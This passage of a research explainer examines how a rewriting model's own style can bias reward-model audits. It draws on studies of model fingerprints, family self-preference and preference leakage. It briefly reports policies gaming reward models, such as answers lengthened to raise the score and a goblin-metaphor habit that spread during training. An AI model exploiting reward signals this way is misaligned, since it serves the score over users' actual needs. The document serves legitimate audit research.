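# Shared style between rewriting models and reward models as a source of error in reward model audits

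## How is a reward model audited with rewritten text, and where can the rewriter's style get in?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. AI developers train chatbots to produce responses that score well, so audits try to find out which properties of a text raise or lower the score. In one common kind of audit, a second language model, the rewriter, edits responses to change a single property (a long answer becomes short, a gloomy one cheerful), and the auditor compares the scores of the two versions. But rewriters also have habits of wording and layout, and these may themselves raise or lower the score, perhaps especially when the reward model shares weights or training data with the rewriter. Part of the effect the auditor attributes to length or cheerfulness would then come from the choice of rewriter.

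### What a reward model is, and what hangs on it

Developers build a reward model from a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This starting network is called the backbone. Developers replace the component that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the score. The new component can be a simple linear "head", which computes the score as a weighted sum of the values in the network's internal representation of the text. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, edits a head of this kind. Most of what a reward model with a linear head can detect in a response therefore depends on the backbone.

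The developers then train the model on preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to the same prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, of which a person or another model preferred y⁺. The usual recipe, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that y⁺ wins:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

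Here x is the prompt and R is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

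Preference datasets record which response annotators chose, but not why. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The lists may have been clearer, or the models that write in lists may also give better answers. A reward model can learn to score lists highly in either case.

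Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, mention several uses for the finished product: training chatbots, picking the best of several sampled responses, evaluating other models. The first of these has the most riding on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot in training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model's role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since it supplies the signal from which the policy learns. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy near its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for where this process ends if it runs to its optimum:

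π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes y in answer to x, and π\* is the probability after training. If the starting model would write two responses equally often, and they differ only in a habit that adds 0.2 points to the reward, the reward model gives the one with the habit only a 55% chance of being preferred. But with β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes that response e² times as often as the other, or about seven times as often.

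Policies trained against reward models have gained reward by writing longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies in three settings. In one, the question-answering dataset WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that favoured metaphors with goblins and gremlins, though OpenAI does not specify whether a trained reward model produced the signal. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but during training the habit also spread to responses without the personality.

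Developers who know of a hidden preference can try to correct it, but they depend on the audit to identify the right property. An audit that attributes an effect of the rewriter's phrasing to cheerfulness would lead them to correct the wrong one. Even correcting the right property can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward and trained a small Llama model with the adjusted reward. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

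### Why auditors rewrite

To trace the source of the goblins, OpenAI compared outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal tended to favour the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, which was enough to find the source. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin" on the reward, because an answer that contains it is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness.

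Length raises the same difficulty. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 between length and score, but long answers also tend to cover more points and give more examples, and the correlation doesn't separate these effects from the effect of length. Reber and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the negative responses happen to contain more typos. The difference in average score between the positive and negative responses then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, however large the dataset. The distortion seems to be large in practice, since this simple comparison gave much bigger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their rewrite-based method did.

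What the auditor is after has a name in statistics, the average treatment effect. In words: take a response, change the one attribute of interest and leave everything else alone, note how much the score changes, and average over many prompts and responses. In symbols:

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where y(1) is the response with the attribute, y(0) is the same response without it, and E stands for the average. If three responses gain 0.5, gain 0.1 and lose 0.3 when they become longer, the average treatment effect of length is 0.1. The figure holds for a particular set of prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that one leading reward model strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides and showed no such preference on a broad mixture of prompts.

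The data never contain both y(1) and y(0), because someone wrote either a long answer or a short one. The rewriter supplies the missing version, following an instruction like the example Reber and colleagues give: "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." The two versions form a counterfactual pair, two texts that should differ only in the target attribute. A short script could change some attributes, such as spacing (Wang and colleagues found a bias toward triple spaces between words). Auditors need a language model for changes such as making a gloomy answer cheerful.

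Language models also make changes they were not asked to make, called off-target changes. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos in nearly every rewrite, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. To limit such changes, Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to make minimal edits, steered their search away from attributes that need large changes, and used rewriters from three companies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports grades out of ten that language models gave its rewrites for quality. GPT-5-mini gave direct rewriting 9.38 for adding an attribute but only 7.97 for removing one, and gave a more guided procedure over 9 for both. High grades suggest that the rewrites changed the target attribute as intended, but the rewrites could still share a style, since a text can do exactly what the instruction asked and still sound like the model that wrote it.

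### An invented pair

Suppose someone asks whether a supermarket basil plant is worth repotting, and the original response is "Not really, theres a dozen seedlings crammed in that pot and most of them die." The auditor asks the rewriter for a positive version, and it returns "Absolutely! There are a dozen seedlings crammed into that pot — and with a little care, most of them will thrive." The reward model scores the original 1.2 and the rewrite 2.0.

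The target attribute, sentiment, has changed as requested. The grammar has also improved, as it would with almost any rewriter. But the rewriter also added a dash and the phrase "with a little care", which nobody requested. Such habits can reveal which model wrote a text, and a model's regularities of wording, syntax and format together make up its stylistic fingerprint. If positive sentiment accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 points gained, the better grammar for 0.1 and the fingerprint for 0.4, an auditor who sees only the total will report 0.8 when the true effect is 0.3. In Bradley–Terry terms, the reward model appears to favour the positive version 69% of the time, when sentiment alone would give 57%. The 0.4 points are the rewriter effect, the part of the difference that comes from the rewriter's style, and would presumably differ with another rewriter.

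Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model. Researchers often use low perplexity as a rough stand-in for familiarity, meaning how typical a text is of the model's own output or its training data. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a phrase has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely ones. Replacing the last token with a rare one of probability 1/1000 raises the perplexity to 20. Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. "With a little care" would have low perplexity for the rewriter that often uses it, and quite possibly for a backbone trained on the same sources.

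### Three links

For the rewriter's style to corrupt an audit, three things have to be true:

1. The rewrite carries the rewriter's style.
2. The reward model rewards that style (or penalises it, in which case the error has the opposite sign).
3. The comparison fails to cancel the style's contribution to the scores.

This error occurs only if all three conditions hold. If the basil rewrite had kept the original wording except where the sentiment required a change, it would not have carried the rewriter's style. If dashes and stock phrases had no effect on the reward model's scores, that style would not have changed the estimate. If both versions had come from the rewriter, each score might have included the same 0.4 points for style, which subtraction would remove. RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, uses this idea by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

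Sharing a model family with the rewriter can affect whether the reward model rewards the rewriter's style, but not whether the rewriter leaves that style in the text. A reward model built on an unrelated backbone could also learn to favor GPT-4o's style from the choices of annotators who like how it writes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found a bias toward model-specific styles, among other problems.

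### How the two models can be related

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model that generates training data can be related to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. The two can be the same model, one can be made by fine-tuning the other (training its weights further) or by training on the other's outputs, or they can belong to the same family, such as two sizes of GPT. Unlike such a judge, a reward model has been trained on preferences, so it can also share preference data or labels with the rewriter. The two can share weights as well, or the reward model's backbone can have been trained on the rewriter's outputs.

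The rewriter and the reward model are most directly linked when they share weights, as when an auditor rewrites with a Llama model and tests a reward model built on the same Llama or a related model. There is good evidence that the backbone affects a reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Llama and Gemma backbones with identical preference data and settings, then had them score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words of agency, like "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, and ranked words of communion, like "love", lower. The two backbones differed in the same way before any preference training, in the probabilities they assigned to the words. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the gap, and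 with Qwen backbones that many did not close it. These results cover only one-word answers about values, so they don't show whether a backbone's turns of phrase survive preference training in the same way.

A reward model can learn to favour a rewriter's style from preference data, even if the two models have entirely different weights. Models write most of the responses in preference datasets, and if annotators often chose those of the rewriter or its siblings, the reward model can learn to treat their style as a sign of quality. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which people ranked responses from 21 models. The reward models never saw a model's name, yet the strongest predictor of their performance on a pair was which models had written the two responses. They also favoured broadly the same models that people did. Labels can come from models as well.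 In RLCD, one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, a model wrote the "worse" response under an instruction to be unhelpful, so no person chose between the responses. Changing the reward model's backbone does not solve these problems, because the preference data can stay the same. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues audited, for example, have Gemma and Llama backbones, but all four learned from the same Skywork data.

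A backbone can also pick up a rewriter's style before preference training, if its developers trained it on text written by the rewriter or a sibling model. This happened within OpenAI, which found many of the goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Between companies, this is the hardest tie to check because, as Li and colleagues point out, most developers do not disclose their training data.

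Shared weights are an unlikely source of error in the audits described so far. Reber and colleagues rewrote text with GPT-4o and tested, among others, a reward model built on Llama 3. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used GPT-4o, to test reward models built on Gemma and Llama. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to test a reward model built on Llama 3.1. None of these rewriters is known to share weights with its target. In all three audits, shared style could still come from preference data or model-written training text. An auditor who switched to a free Llama rewriter to save money would also introduce shared weights when testing a Llama-based reward model.

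## Do rewrites carry the rewriting model's own style?

Rewrites carry a style that the original lacked. Much of that style looks the same across rewriting models from different companies, and the part specific to one model or model family seems weaker in rewrites than in text a model writes from scratch.

### How to detect a fingerprint

To test whether models have recognizable styles, researchers give several models the same prompts, train a classifier on most of the answers to identify which model wrote each one, and test it on the rest. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 10,000 training texts from each. Their classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of the test texts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

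Most of the signal is in word choice. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of every response, accuracy was still 88.9%. A simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and adjacent word pairs reached 85.5%. Characteristic terms included "certainly" and "such as" for GPT-4o and "according to" for Claude. Layout also helps. When they replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only headings, lists and bold type, a classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

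Other classifiers also use syntax, by counting sequences of parts of speech such as adjective–noun–verb. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) adapts such features from *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern and colleagues, 2024) and combines them with word counts, layout and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). Its classifier had to tell apart eight models, each from a different family, and was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Cutting up to 15 words from each end of every response and removing formatting, capitals and punctuation lowered accuracy to 67%. Paraphrasing the responses with GPT-4o mini instead lowered it to 72%, and doing both lowered it to 56%. Neither treatment alone removed the fingerprint, which is evidently spread through the text.

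### One model or a whole family

Models from the same family write more alike than models from different families, but a classifier can usually still tell them apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, and it picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy on pairs of sizes was between 63% and 86%, while it was 96% or more for every pair of similar-sized chat models from different families. Modarres and colleagues found a similar pattern for Llama, where the classifier separated pairs of models only 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But accuracy was 94% for two versions of Mistral Small, and over 99% for a Mistral model and a smaller one distilled from it (trained to imitate it).

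A model's style can depend more on its training data than on its base model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of a Llama and a Gemma model on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. The researchers also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could then tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. So an auditor who checks only whether the rewriter and the reward model's backbone belong to the same model family could miss a similarity in style that comes from shared training data.

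### Two fingerprints in one text

These classifiers mostly classified text that a model had written from scratch. In an audit, the rewriter starts from someone else's text, often another model's, and the result may carry the style of both the rewriter and the original author.

Classifiers can often identify which model wrote a response even after another model has rewritten it. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every response from their five models, translate it into Chinese, or summarise it in a paragraph, and then trained new classifiers on the results. The classifiers correctly identified the original model for 91.4% of the paraphrases, 91.8% of the translations and 58.1% of the summaries. Since few of the original words can survive translation into Chinese, they conclude that a model is identifiable partly by the content of its responses. For example, ChatGPT tends to give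 background and detail, while Claude gives the key points.

This test can't show how much of its own style GPT-4o mini added. It had rewritten every text, so its style was present in all five groups and couldn't help the classifier tell them apart. Detecting the rewriter's style requires training a classifier on unedited text, with the rewriter among the candidate authors, and then testing it on rewrites. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Ship of Theseus*, with models that are now long out of date. Their classifier was trained to recognise human writers and six language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. It attributed most of ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT and most of PaLM 2's to PaLM 2, regardless of who wrote the originals. With Dipper and Pegasus, two dedicated paraphrasing tools, its errors were spread more evenly over the candidates, so the classifier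 probably wasn't just confused by edited text.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a rewrite can carry the styles of both the model that wrote the original and the model that rewrote it. The rewrite then differs in style from the original in two ways, because the rewriter adds its own habits and removes some of the source model's. Suppose a reward model gives a response 0.3 points for the source model's style. If the rewriter keeps two thirds of that style, worth 0.2 points, and adds habits of its own worth 0.4, the score rises by 0.3 from style alone. This figure depends on who wrote the original as well as on who rewrote it. Human originals have no source model's style to lose, so an audit of the same reward model with the same rewriter could produce a different error.

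Asking a rewriting model to adopt a particular style doesn't reliably remove its own. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, gave two open models, OLMo and GLM, three sample passages by another model and asked them to rewrite text in that style. The edits hardly moved towards the requested style and instead moved towards the rewriting model's own, with 38% of OLMo's edits attributed to OLMo. Tian dropped this part of the study because it depended on the edits changing the style as requested.

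### How the original pulls on the rewriter

A rewriter reads the original before it writes, and text that a model has just read can change how it writes. Tian measured this effect in conversations where one model answers the first four turns and a second model then takes over without notice. A classifier scored how much the second model's next reply resembled the first model's writing. The score was 6.52 logits higher than for the second model's reply in a conversation of its own, which multiplies the odds that the classifier assigns to the first model by almost 700.

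Paraphrasing the earlier turns reduced the original shift of 6.52 logits by 2.73 when GPT-6 Luna restated them in its own words, and by 4.33 when the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, so between two and four logits remained. Tian also had a third model rewrite the history in its own style, and the replies then moved towards that model by 1.96 logits (1.14 with stricter checks that the rewriting had preserved the content). This result is the best evidence that style causes the shift, because the topic and the request stayed the same while the style changed.

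Tian studied replies in a conversation, which is a looser task than rewriting, so the effect sizes may not carry over to rewrites. If rewriters also shift towards the earlier author's style, a rewrite should sound less like the rewriter and more like the original's author than the rewriter's other writing does. The choice of rewriter would also matter. When Tian had closed models take over from open ones, GPT-6.1 Sol moved towards the earlier author by 0.21 logits and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 3.98. The open models moved by 6.8 to 12.9 logits.

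### The style that rewriters share

A classifier that identifies the source of a text relies on differences between models, so it doesn't show which habits they share. Finding those habits requires comparing rewrites with their originals. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, took 300 personal stories written by people, averaging 244 words, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each one under three different instructions. He measured 13 markers of style, such as word length, commas and contractions, in the resulting 2,700 rewrites.

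When told simply to improve the story and preserve its meaning, all three models shifted each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Words became longer and more varied, commas rose by 67% and contractions fell by 31%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Van Nuenen expressed each change in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The average over the 13 markers was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. He chose the markers from earlier research on style, so the models may not agree on other features. For example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged clauses and produced four or five fewer sentences per story, while Claude split them and produced nine more.

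The rewrites were also more predictable than the originals. Van Nuenen measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old and small model, and found that all three rewriters lowered it. The drop was largest for GPT-5.4 (d = 1.18), which had changed the 13 markers least, and smallest for Gemini (d = 0.19), which had changed them most, so the apparent strength of a rewriter's effect depends on the measure.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars. Students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised them in response to an expert's comments. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments. In a plot of embeddings of all the versions, the students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were large,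 and for all three models they went mostly in the same direction, towards a region that contained no human essay. This only partly shows how models differ from human editors, because the students were revising their own work and would be expected to preserve their own voice better than an outside editor would. The embeddings also mainly represent meaning, so the plot is only indirect evidence about style.

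How much of a rewriter's style is peculiar to one family is harder to say. The most direct evidence comes from 40 prompts in which Modarres and colleagues asked eight models to rewrite a supplied passage. They had trained their classifier on other sets of prompts. It was right for 85% of explanations and 95% of advice, but for only 36% of rewrites. The results differ widely by model:

| Model | Explanations traced to it | Rewrites traced to it |
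|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.5% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 87.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 12.5% |

For GPT-4.1 and Qwen, the classifier did no better than guessing. The individual figures are rough, with 40 texts per cell, and there is some sign that a classifier trained specifically on rewrites might do better. Subtracting the average embedding of all eight models' answers to a prompt from each answer's embedding removes what the answers have in common. This adjustment raised accuracy on rewrites from 30% to 49%. So rewrites do carry the rewriting model's own style, but a good deal of shared content and phrasing obscures it.

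Several of the audits in the previous section used GPT-4o as the rewriter. If it behaves like GPT-4.1, its rewrites may contain little that marks them as OpenAI's, and a reward model from a related family would have little to respond to. The rewrites could still be full of dashes and long words, a style common to many models. Errors from that style would appear with reward models of every family, and using several rewriters would do less to reduce them.

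### What decides the dose

The wording of the instruction makes some difference. Van Nuenen's models changed the stories about as much when he asked them simply to rewrite (an average d of 1.16) as when he asked for an improvement (1.11). Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone cut the average by 32%, to 0.76, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction as before. The rise in emotional words shrank by more than half, while the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such a request limits what models add more than what they remove.

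Van Nuenen didn't test a request for minimal edits, which is closer to what auditors ask for. Abdulhai and colleagues did, and GPT-5 mini's revisions still showed large shifts in meaning. Meaning could change even when a model was told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and stated that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's point. However, the prompts in this experiment included an expert's comments, which may have led to bigger changes than the instruction alone would have. An auditor's prompt contains no such comments, but in the audit by Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the target attribute. Nobody yet knows how much rewriter style a minimal-edit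 prompt removes. The nearest figure is van Nuenen's 32%, which is for a different request.

The amount of new text also matters. To triple the length of a 50-word answer, the rewriter has to compose 100 words, whereas it could shorten a 150-word answer just by deleting sentences. An estimate of the effect of length might therefore contain more rewriter style when the auditor lengthens responses than when they shorten them. Longer passages are also easier to trace. After paraphrasing and normalisation, Modarres and colleagues could trace only 22% to 27% of 50-word extracts, depending on where in the response they came from, compared with about 50% of complete responses.

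The target attribute probably also affects how much of its own style the rewriter adds, though these studies varied the instruction and the model but not the attribute. Changing sentiment may require replacing only a few words, while changing complexity affects nearly every sentence. Some attributes also overlap with the style that rewriting models share. Rewriting lengthens words and removes contractions whatever the auditor asked for, so an audit of formality would have difficulty separating the target attribute from the rewriter's style. Sentiment has the same problem to a lesser degree, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models roughly doubled both positive and negative language in the essays.

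Passes after the first seem to make little difference. Tripto and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each text three times in a row and scored how well their best classifier could still identify the original author. The score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after the first pass, then to 0.31 and 0.29. On news articles, they also scored a classifier as if ChatGPT were the true author of its paraphrases. That score was 0.65 after one pass and 0.66 after three, so by that measure the first pass added nearly all of the rewriter's style that three passes would.

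## Do reward models favour text from related models?

Reward models tend to rank text from their backbone's own family slightly higher than other reward models do. Shared preference data can have a similar effect, even between models with different weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from responses that a model wrote from scratch. None of the studies compared rewrites by related and unrelated models, so applying their findings to audits requires inference.

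### A lean towards the family

The most direct test is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about a benchmark for reward models. The researchers had reward models with Llama, Qwen and Tulu backbones score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. (Tulu is a set of open chat models that the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further.) Reward models' scores can span different ranges, so the researchers converted each reward model's scores for a prompt into ranks and averaged the ranks across prompts.

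A reward model that ranks Qwen's responses first isn't necessarily biased, because Qwen's responses may be the best. To get round this, Malik and colleagues compared reward models with each other on the same responses. Suppose the average ranks came out as follows, with 1 the best (the numbers are invented):

| | Llama's responses | Qwen's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based reward models | 3.0 | 4.0 |
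| Qwen-based reward models | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Both groups put Llama's responses ahead, so at first sight the Qwen-based models don't favour their own family. But they rank Qwen's responses 0.4 places higher than the Llama-based models do. The responses are the same in both rows, so a difference in their quality can't be the reason. In symbols, write the average rank that a group of reward models r gives to responses by model c as

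rank(r, c) = q(c) + b(r, c)

where q(c) is the part common to all reward models, including quality, and b(r, c) is the part peculiar to the group. Subtracting the ranks that two groups give to the same responses removes q(c):

rank(r, c) − rank(r′, c) = b(r, c) − b(r′, c)

Malik and colleagues found a difference in the expected direction for all three families. They describe it as slight but statistically significant.

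The subtraction removes quality only if the reward models are equally good at recognising it, and on some tasks they are not. On the benchmark's maths problems, where a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, the best Qwen-based model trained on both of the paper's preference datasets was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the Llama-based model of similar size. If Qwen's chat models are also better at maths, a Qwen-based reward model could rank their answers higher because it detects that they are correct. This probably explains little of the lean, since the 977 prompts came from a pool of general chat requests.

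The subtraction also removes any preference that all the reward models share. If dashes and long words raise the score whatever the backbone, their effect is part of q(c) and is subtracted along with quality. Only the response to the family-specific part of a model's output remains, and the previous section showed that this part is weak in many rewrites. Ranks don't give the size of the effect in reward points. A difference of 0.4 places could correspond to a tenth of a point or to several points, so an auditor can't use these results to correct an estimate.

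Complete responses also differ in content, and a reward model may favour a related model's responses for what they cover. A rewrite keeps most of the original's content, so this part of the preference would depend on which model wrote the original. Suppose GPT-4o rewrites a Llama model's response, and the reward model has a Llama backbone. If the reward model also favours Llama's phrasing, replacing that phrasing lowers the rewrite's score. The auditor would then underestimate how much the reward model values the attribute GPT-4o added, even though the rewriter and the reward model are unrelated.

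### Shared weights and shared data

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for the paper, varying the backbone and the preference data. The two datasets were the Skywork mix, with 80,000 preference pairs, and the Tulu mix, with 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had chosen the better response. When they compared only reward models trained on the same data, each group still favoured text from its own model family. The backbone therefore has an effect that the choice of preference data doesn't explain.

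The training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on the Tulu mix ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork mix did. Malik and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the Tulu mix contains responses written by an early version of Tulu. Second, the developers used the same mix to train a later version. A chatbot and a reward model trained on the same preferences will tend to favour the same kind of writing, even if neither has learned from the other's text. A rewriter trained on the same preferences as the reward model could therefore have learned the stylistic habits that the reward model scores highly.

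LLM judges sometimes favour their own style. If GPT-4o does this when it produces the labels, a reward model trained on them could also learn to favour GPT-4o's style.

Reward models that share a pretrained network can still differ in how much they favour a given model's text. Tulu and the official Llama 3.1 chat models start from the same network, yet reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on the Llama chat models did. Their shared pretraining can't explain this difference, which presumably comes from the later training that turned the network into two different chat models. To judge how closely a rewriter is related to a reward model, an auditor should therefore check which version of the backbone the developers started from, as well as its family.

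Verhoeven and colleagues looked more closely at what reward models learn from preference data. All their reward models had small Llama 3.2 backbones, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of lineage. For each dataset, they trained reward models on 25 subsets of the data, with each preference pair missing from five of the subsets, and compared how the reward models did on pairs they had and hadn't seen. The reward models did worse on pairs where people had chosen a response from a model that usually lost. The drop was moderate for pairs in the training data and substantial for new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate each model's idiosyncrasies with being preferred, and memorise the exceptions.

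An auditor's rewrites are always new text, so a reward model can't have memorised exceptions for them, and any preference it has learned for the rewriter's style would probably affect every rewrite. This calls for caution because Verhoeven and colleagues measured associations and didn't test whether editing a response's style changed its score. The reward models' preferences also broadly matched people's, so the models may have partly learned real differences in quality.

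### What a backbone passes on

The lean towards a backbone's own family doesn't show how a preference gets from the backbone into the score. The best evidence on this concerns values and comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question and so always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the choice of backbone accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

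Christian and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 variants of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models favoured words to do with agency and the Gemma-based models favoured words to do with communion, as in the first section. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the reward models inherited a preference related to meaning, because a model that simply favoured the word "love" would rank it highly for both questions. For words to do with authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models ran in the same direction for both kinds of question, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves.

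The split in the backbones' own word probabilities was already there before chat training. Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between Llama and Gemma as a reward. The formula for the optimal policy in the first section can be rearranged to recover the reward from the policies before and after training:

R(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

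If Gemma is the starting policy and Llama the final one, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Used directly, it gives large values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a trillion under the other gets a log ratio of 6.9, though nobody would notice the difference. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability, which gives

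½(p + q)(log q − log p)

with p the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" came second from the bottom, at −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

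In the training runs described in the first section, Christian and colleagues saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest in the first copy, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. Training on a different dataset, Unified Feedback, made little difference. Training on more pairs narrowed the gap, but two reward models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

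Preferences about style might not last through training as well as preferences about values. Most preference pairs contrast two ways of writing, but few bear on whether freedom is better than love, so training has many more opportunities to overwrite a preference about style. Christian and colleagues write that RLHF deals effectively with style and tone, and that values acquired in pretraining are harder to change. They also note, from their earlier work, that reward models are less sensitive than language models to grammar and stylistic variation. However, the lean that Malik and colleagues found in complete responses remained after training on 80,000 pairs or more. It could come from inherited preferences about style, content, or both.

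### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues measured how the effect changes with the kind of relationship between models, but they studied LLM judges, not reward models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of a smaller model, called students, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

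Like Malik and colleagues, they controlled for response quality by having different judges compare the same responses. For each student, they took the win rate its own teacher gave it, subtracted its average win rate across the two judges, and divided the result by that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 40% with the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

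With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The preference is therefore not universal, even when the judge is the student's own teacher. Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to compare different degrees of relatedness:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
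|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs and answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

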